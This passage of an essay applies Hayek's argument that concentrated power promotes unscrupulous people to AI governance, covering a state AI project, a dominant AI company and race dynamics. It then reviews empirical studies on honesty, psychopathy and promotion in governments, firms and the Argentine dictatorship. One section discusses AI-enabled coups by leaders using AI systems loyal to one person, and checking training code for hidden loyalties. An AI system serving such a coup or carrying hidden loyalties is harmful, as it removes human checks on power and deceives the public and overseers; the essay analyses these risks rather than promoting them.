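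The same document treats the staff as a danger. It warns that the Chinese Communist Party uses people's family ties to recruit sources, and many researchers in American laboratories are Chinese nationals. Security officers would presumably have to investigate or exclude colleagues because of their relatives. If conscientious people resigned over such work, those who remained would fill the senior posts.

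This case is the closest of the four to Hayek's mechanism. It still differs greatly from the Gestapo, because a decent person can believe that national defence justifies secrecy and weapons.

Good design could reduce the danger. A statute could list the purposes for which the project may use its systems. Outside experts could examine the training code for hidden loyalties. The project could also release models almost as capable as the ones it uses, as Plan A recommends for companies, so that its leaders would have less advantage over everyone else. These measures would limit what a bad leader could do. To affect who becomes a leader, the statute would also have to protect staff who refuse an order or report it to Congress, so that they would not lose their careers for having scruples.

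### A company that dominates compute

CFG's *Advanced AI possible futures* warns that power over AI may also concentrate in private hands, among model developers, chip suppliers and data centre owners. Alexander thinks that by default one company will win the AI race as Google won search, but would also collect the income that now goes to workers. Such a company would have no plan for society, and most of its staff would do ordinary commercial work. But it could refuse to serve a person or a country unless a government made a general rule against this, and the public could not dismiss its chief executive.

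In chapter 13, Hayek prefers private monopolies to state ones. A private monopoly is rarely complete or lasting, he argues, while a state protects its own monopolies from competition and criticism. But where monopoly is unavoidable, he favours strong state control over it, and he doubts any state could leave an enormous concentration of power entirely in private hands. Alexander describes one possible outcome, in which the winning company gradually merges with the most ruthless and ambitious parts of the government. The country would then have something like a single state project, but without any safeguards legislators might have written for one.

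### What a race selects for

A race between companies also selects leaders. The head of a laboratory who holds back a model for six months of safety tests may lose customers, investors and staff to a rival who does not. If these losses are large enough, cautious leaders will become less cautious, resign or fall behind. Hayek's dictator is in a similar position, because he would fail if he kept to ordinary morals. Scher and colleagues describe AI developers who fear catastrophe as stuck in a collective action problem. They report that Elon Musk has indicated he takes part because the race would happen without him.

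The two selection processes favour somewhat different people. In Hayek's account, totalitarian government rewards people who will do things they know to be wrong. A race between AI companies rewards people who will risk other people's lives, though some of these risk-takers may sincerely believe that their own company is the safest. Anyone who resigns in protest during a race can also go to work for a rival, but the existence of rivals protects nobody if one company builds a system it cannot control.

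The safety rules that Hayek accepts could make a race less harmful without creating a very powerful office. If every developer has to pass the same test, skipping it no longer brings an advantage, and a cautious manager can compete. This is harder between countries, because somebody has to enforce the rule. Krier fears that Plan A would turn the race into a more dangerous contest between states. The AI Futures Project replies that countries with the means to slow down together could manage a race much better than they can now.

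### When machines replace officials

Hayek's dictator needs people to run the camps and the propaganda ministry. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* (2025) observes that every government depends on soldiers, civil servants and workers, and that this dependence spreads power through society. Advanced AI could end that dependence, because a leader could replace these people with systems loyal to one person. The leader would not have to automate the whole army, since Forethought notes that past coups have succeeded with just a few battalions.

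If machines carried out orders instead of people, much of the mechanism Hayek described would disappear. Officials would no longer gain promotion by being willing to carry out cruel orders. The leader would also have less need for a mass following, and so for a common enemy to unite it. Even a tender-hearted person, whom Frank Knight thought unlikely to get the job of whipping-master, might keep it if a machine did the whipping, but someone would still have to give the order.

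It would also remove a check on the leader. Fisher points out in *Liberty by Design* that institutions often avoid illegal acts because their employees might refuse or tell the public, and that most soldiers would not fire on civilians even under direct orders. Hayek gives this little weight because he assumes that a totalitarian regime will find somebody willing. But finding willing people takes time, and some of the people the regime approaches may resist or warn others. A leader with obedient machines would not have to search, so the character of subordinates would matter much less than it did for Hayek and the leader's own character would matter more.

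Designers could try to build AI systems that refuse some orders. In Plan A's scenario, governments come to trust AI systems and, around 2040, give them the final say over nuclear weapons. Human leaders keep control of day-to-day policy, but Alexander explains that the AI would refuse if one of them tried to launch the missiles as part of a coup. This would restore the check if the training worked. It would also give great power to whoever decides which orders the AI refuses, and in a secret project the public might never learn who that was.

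## Does concentrated power select unscrupulous people?

Critics of centralized AI governance mostly assume that unscrupulous people end up in powerful posts. To find out whether they do, researchers need to know who applies for such posts and whom the people in charge promote. They also need to compare institutions with different concentrations of power, because Hayek thinks the tendency gets stronger as power becomes more concentrated. If dishonest people had the same advantage in a parish council as in a dictatorship, that advantage would not be an argument against dictatorship in particular.

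Few studies measure people's character before they have any power and then track who gets it. Those that do are the most useful, because they separate selection from the effects of holding office.

### Why repeated selection matters

Suppose that 5 per cent of the candidates for junior posts in a ministry are unscrupulous, and that each of them is three times as likely to get a post as any other candidate. Among 100 candidates, the 5 unscrupulous ones then have the same weight as 15 ordinary ones. They compete with 95 others, so they get 15 of every 110 posts, or about 14 per cent, and the ministry would still consist mainly of decent people.

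Now suppose the ministry fills its middle ranks from the junior ones and its top ranks from the middle ones, and that being unscrupulous helps just as much each time. Each round of selection triples the ratio of unscrupulous people to others, from 5:95 among applicants to 15:95 in the junior ranks, 45:95 in the middle ranks and 135:95 at the top. Unscrupulous people now hold about 32 per cent of the middle posts and 59 per cent of the top ones, although they made up only 5 per cent of applicants and nobody intended this result.

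The outcome is very sensitive to the assumptions. If 10 per cent of the applicants were unscrupulous, they would end up with 75 per cent of the top posts. If they were only 1.2 times as likely to succeed as others, their share would rise from 5 per cent to 8. And if selectors could recognize them and chose them a third as often as others, they would hold almost none of the top posts. The advantage may also change from one level to the next, since ruthlessness that wins someone a junior post could be a handicap in a job that depends on allies. Evidence that unscrupulous people sometimes rise is therefore not enough to show that concentrated power selects for them.

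### Who wants to work for the government?

To study the honesty of would-be officials, Hanna and Wang (2014), in *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, recruited 669 final-year students at seven universities in Bangalore. Each student rolled a die 42 times in private and reported the results, and higher numbers earned more money. No single report could prove that a student had lied, but a very high total over 42 rolls was suspicious. About 34 per cent of the students reported totals that fewer than 1 per cent of honest people would reach.

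The students who cheated on the dice task were 6.3 per cent more likely to want a government job. To check whether cheating on the task was related to corruption, Hanna and Wang gave it to 165 government nurses, whose attendance an earlier project had checked at random over two years. Nurses with above-median dice totals were 7.1 per cent more likely to be fraudulently absent from work.

In Denmark the pattern is the opposite. For *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service* (2018), Barfort, Harmon and colleagues tested 862 students of law, economics and political science at the University of Copenhagen. The students thought of a number, watched a die roll and reported whether they had guessed correctly, 40 times in all. They earned a small payment for each correct guess they reported. Those who ranked public administration among their top two of eight careers cheated an estimated 36 per cent of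 the time, and the others 46 per cent. Among students who almost never cheated, 53 per cent preferred public service, compared with about 35 per cent of those who cheated at least half the time. Studying these subjects can lead to power, since every Danish deputy secretary and about 40 per cent of members of parliament had a degree in one of them.

One possible explanation for the difference is corruption. Where officials take bribes, a dishonest person can expect to do well in office, and an honest one may not want such colleagues. Corruption and bad recruitment would then sustain each other. Barfort and colleagues could not test this, because all their students were considering the same Danish state, but they could test the effect of pay. Danish graduates start on about 5,000 kroner ($830) a month less in the public sector than in the private sector, while many developing countries pay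 officials more than private employers do. When students chose between the sectors at various hypothetical salaries, the honesty gap narrowed as public pay rose, and it reversed once the public job paid 10,000 kroner a month more. Differences in generosity and in how much students cared about pay accounted for about 30 per cent of the original gap.

Russia, where corruption is notorious, is a problem for the corruption explanation. Gans-Morse, Kalgin and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Selection into Public Service When Corruption is Widespread*, ran similar games with students at two Russian universities. Students who wanted public-sector jobs were less willing to cheat or bribe than those who wanted private-sector ones. Widespread corruption evidently does not determine who applies for public-sector jobs.

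These experiments come closer than most research to measuring people's scruples before they take office. They count against Borders's claim that politics itself selects for sociopathy, because honest Danes seem to be attracted to government work. But cheating at dice for a few kroner is far less serious than shooting hostages, and most of these students were considering ordinary administrative careers. The Danish salary questions show that changing what a post offers can change who wants it, but the researchers didn't vary how much power the post carried, which is the reward that matters to Hayek.

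### Who rises in companies and democracies?

People who want a powerful post usually need someone else to choose them for it. Anderson, Sharps and colleagues (2020), in *People with Disagreeable Personalities*, followed two groups of students into their careers. They measured how selfish, combative and manipulative the students were before entering the labour market, and how much power each had at work about 14 years later. Disagreeable participants had no more power than others, while extraverts had more.

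Anderson and colleagues also found that disagreeable participants intimidated people more at work, which helped them gain power, but were less generous and cooperative, which reduced their power. The two effects roughly cancelled out. This is good evidence against the idea that nasty people generally get ahead, because the researchers measured personality before they measured power. It also suggests that the result might change if an organization stopped rewarding generosity, perhaps because its leaders no longer needed anyone's goodwill. Only the advantage of intimidation would then remain. A very powerful institution might be like that, but Anderson and colleagues did not study one.

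Psychopathy, which combines callousness with impulsiveness and a lack of remorse, is closer to what Hayek had in mind. *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Credé, 2019), a meta-analysis of 92 samples, found that people with more psychopathic tendencies were slightly more likely to emerge as leaders and slightly less effective once they led. Their advantage in becoming leaders is much closer to the 1.2 in the invented ministry than to the 3. It could still add up over several promotions, but only if it persisted at every level, and their weaker performance as leaders is a reason to doubt that it would.

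Most evidence about elected politicians concerns their ability. In *Who Becomes a Politician?*, Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017) used population records to compare Sweden's municipal politicians and members of parliament with the people they represent. On average, the politicians scored higher on the intelligence and leadership tests that Swedish men took when they enlisted for military service, even in comparisons within families. This result is encouraging about politicians' competence, but capable politicians can still be dishonest.

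Research on the honesty of politicians is thinner. Nai and Toros (2020), in *The peculiar personality of strongmen*, cite a survey in which Danish politicians scored higher than voters on honesty and humility. But the politicians described themselves, and a dishonest politician would have good reason to give flattering answers. Nai and Toros also cite less comforting findings, including that candidates whom experts consider more psychopathic tend to win more votes.

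### Who serves a dictatorship?

Argentina's last military dictatorship left unusually good records of the people who carried out its repression. In *Why Underachievers Dominate Secret Police Organizations*, Scharpf and Gläßel (2020) traced all 4,287 army officers who graduated from the military academy between 1947 and 1975. Of these, 152 served in Intelligence Battalion 601, the secret police unit at the centre of the regime's kidnappings, torture and killings. Officers could ask to join the unit, and according to a former member it had no special entry requirements.

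The Argentine army forced out officers it had passed over too often for promotion, so a poor record at the academy threatened an officer's career. Scharpf and Gläßel estimate that an infantry officer who came top of his class had a 2.5 per cent chance of serving in the battalion, compared with 9 per cent for one who came bottom. Members of the battalion stayed in the army 16 months longer on average than officers with similar grades, and retired at higher ranks. The commanders tended to put the weakest graduates in the department that carried out the kidnappings.

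Much of this fits Hayek's account. The work was repugnant, officers with better prospects mostly avoided it, and the regime rewarded those who did it. Officers at the bottom of the class were 3.6 times as likely to join as those at the top, a slightly larger ratio than in the invented ministry. But Scharpf and Gläßel had data on grades and no measure of scruple, so they cannot tell whether the best graduates stayed away because of their consciences or because they had better offers. Their estimate also implies that about nine out of ten officers at the very bottom of the class never joined. Testing Hayek's claim would require knowing whether the few who did join had fewer scruples than equally desperate classmates who did not.

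Service in the battalion did not lead to the top of the regime either. Most of the army's generals had been among the academy's better graduates and had risen by ordinary promotion. So most of the men who ordered the killings had not built their careers by carrying them out.

Scharpf and Gläßel think that ordinary career worries explain more than sadism or ideology does. University Post's *What do PhD students and ICE agents have in common?* describes later work by Scharpf with the same emphasis. If they are right, the truth is in one way worse than Hayek's theory, because a regime would not need to find unusually bad people. It could put ordinary people under pressure and offer them a way out.

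Rulers may also prefer weak subordinates. In *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin model a ruler who needs a minister to protect him from plots. A capable minister is better at judging how dangerous a plot is, and therefore also when to join one. A ruler who feels insecure may therefore choose a mediocre minister, accepting worse protection in return for loyalty. In The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), one of the two economists called this a "toy model" that gives a rough idea of how things work but not precise forecasts. McMahon and Slantchev, whom Scharpf and Gläßel cite, disagree with the model's conclusion and argue that a ruler should always want skilled guards and should limit their resources rather than their skill.

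The trade-off between loyalty and competence predicts that officials will be the least able, which does not support Hayek's claim that they will be the least scrupulous. A mediocre minister stays loyal because he cannot tell when treason would benefit him, and he may be kind. In the model, a ruler even has a reason to avoid the most unscrupulous candidates, because they would be the first to betray him. Hayek's dictator needs people who will do anything to others but will not betray him, and such people may be rare.

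The most direct evidence about the character of strongmen comes from Nai and Toros. They asked more than 1,800 scholars to rate 157 candidates in 81 elections between 2016 and 2019, with about six scholars rating each candidate. They then compared 14 leaders whom observers often call autocrats, including Vladimir Putin, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan and Donald Trump, with the other 143 candidates. On a scale from 0 to 4, the 14 averaged 3.05 for psychopathy and the others 2.15. The gap was smaller but still clear between the 14 and the other right-wing candidates, who averaged 2.55.

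These figures are weaker evidence about selection than they seem. The experts had watched the leaders govern, and anyone who sees a president threaten journalists will probably rate him as callous. Some of the leaders had also been in power for many years, so the ratings cannot separate the character they brought to office from how holding office changed them. Nai and Toros included only autocrats who had won power, while their comparison group included candidates who had lost. All 14 autocrats also led countries that Nai and Toros class as electoral democracies, so if they were unusually ruthless when they first won office, voters rather than a system of concentrated power selected them.

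### Does the tendency grow as power becomes more concentrated?

Hayek predicts that selection differs between systems, and the evidence on this is the poorest. Besley and Reynal-Querol (2011), in *Do democracies select more educated leaders?*, compared more than 1,400 national leaders who held office between 1848 and 2004 and found that democracies were about 20 per cent more likely to select highly educated leaders, even after allowing for lasting differences between countries and changes over time. This is the right kind of comparison, but education is a poor guide to whether someone has scruples. For example, Joseph Goebbels, who ran the propaganda ministry Hayek gives as an example, had a doctorate.

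A similar comparison of leaders' honesty would have to allow for differences between countries' populations. *Citizens in democratic countries have more benevolent traits, fewer malevolent traits* describes a large survey in which people in more democratic countries reported more kindness and less callousness and manipulation. If those answers are accurate, a dictatorship might have worse leaders partly because it draws them from a worse pool of candidates. The dictatorship may have made the pool worse, but that would be corruption of a whole society rather than selection of unscrupulous leaders.

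Britain and Sweden provide a cruder, historical test, and neither came to be run by anyone resembling Himmler. Clement Attlee's Labour government, which took office in Britain in 1945, nationalized the coal mines, railways, gas and electricity. In 1947 it also took the power to direct people into particular jobs, though it rarely used that power. Labour lost the 1951 election and handed over to Winston Churchill. Sweden's Social Democrats led almost every government from 1932 to 1976, greatly expanded taxes and public services, and left office when they lost an election.

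Hayek answered this objection more than once. In his 1956 foreword to *The Road to Serfdom*, he accepted that six years of Labour government had not produced a totalitarian state, but argued that the most important effect of extensive government control was a slow change in the character of the people. In the 1976 preface, he added that "socialism" had come to mean mainly redistribution through taxes and the welfare state. He said he had used the word to mean nationalization and central planning, and by that definition Sweden was less socialist than Britain.

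The reply about definitions is fair and matches what Hayek wrote in 1944. Swedish governments taxed private firms heavily but let them decide what to make, so nobody had to impose a single ranking of aims on the country. Britain is a harder case because Labour took over whole industries and kept many wartime controls, but most of the economy remained private and voters could still dismiss the government. The two countries are therefore good evidence that a large state need not promote unscrupulous people, but they do not show what would happen under a comprehensive plan. The reply about national character concerns corruption in Acton's sense, not selection.

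Hayek's definition protects the claim but leaves few cases to test it on. Most of the regimes that planned a whole economy in peacetime came to power through revolution, civil war or foreign occupation, which also favour ruthless people. Stalin rose in a party that had just fought a civil war, so we cannot tell from his career how much of the selection for ruthlessness was due to planning.

Nikita Khrushchev's career supports Hayek only in part. He helped carry out Stalin's purges in Moscow and Ukraine, so he had shown the willingness to do terrible things that Hayek says a totalitarian system requires of its officials. The system promoted him, but he did fewer such things when he no longer had Stalin above him. Once in power, he denounced Stalin and released huge numbers of prisoners from the camps.

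### How much support does each part have?

The evidence supports some parts of the selection claim much better than others, partly because many of the studies measured something other than how scrupulous people are.

| Part of the claim | Support | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrupulous people are more likely to seek powerful posts | Mixed: true of students in India, false in Denmark and Russia | Cheating and bribery in games, which is close to scruple, but for ordinary government jobs |
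| Scrupulous people avoid posts that require wrongful acts | Suggestive, from one dictatorship | Academy grades, which reflect competence and career prospects |
| Readiness to do wrong leads to promotion | Moderate within a secret police force, weak in ordinary workplaces | Length of service and rank in Argentina; personality and power at work elsewhere |
| Rulers choose bad people as subordinates | Mostly theoretical | Loyalty and competence |
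| The tendency grows as power becomes more concentrated | Almost untested | Leaders' education, and experts' opinions of leaders already in office |
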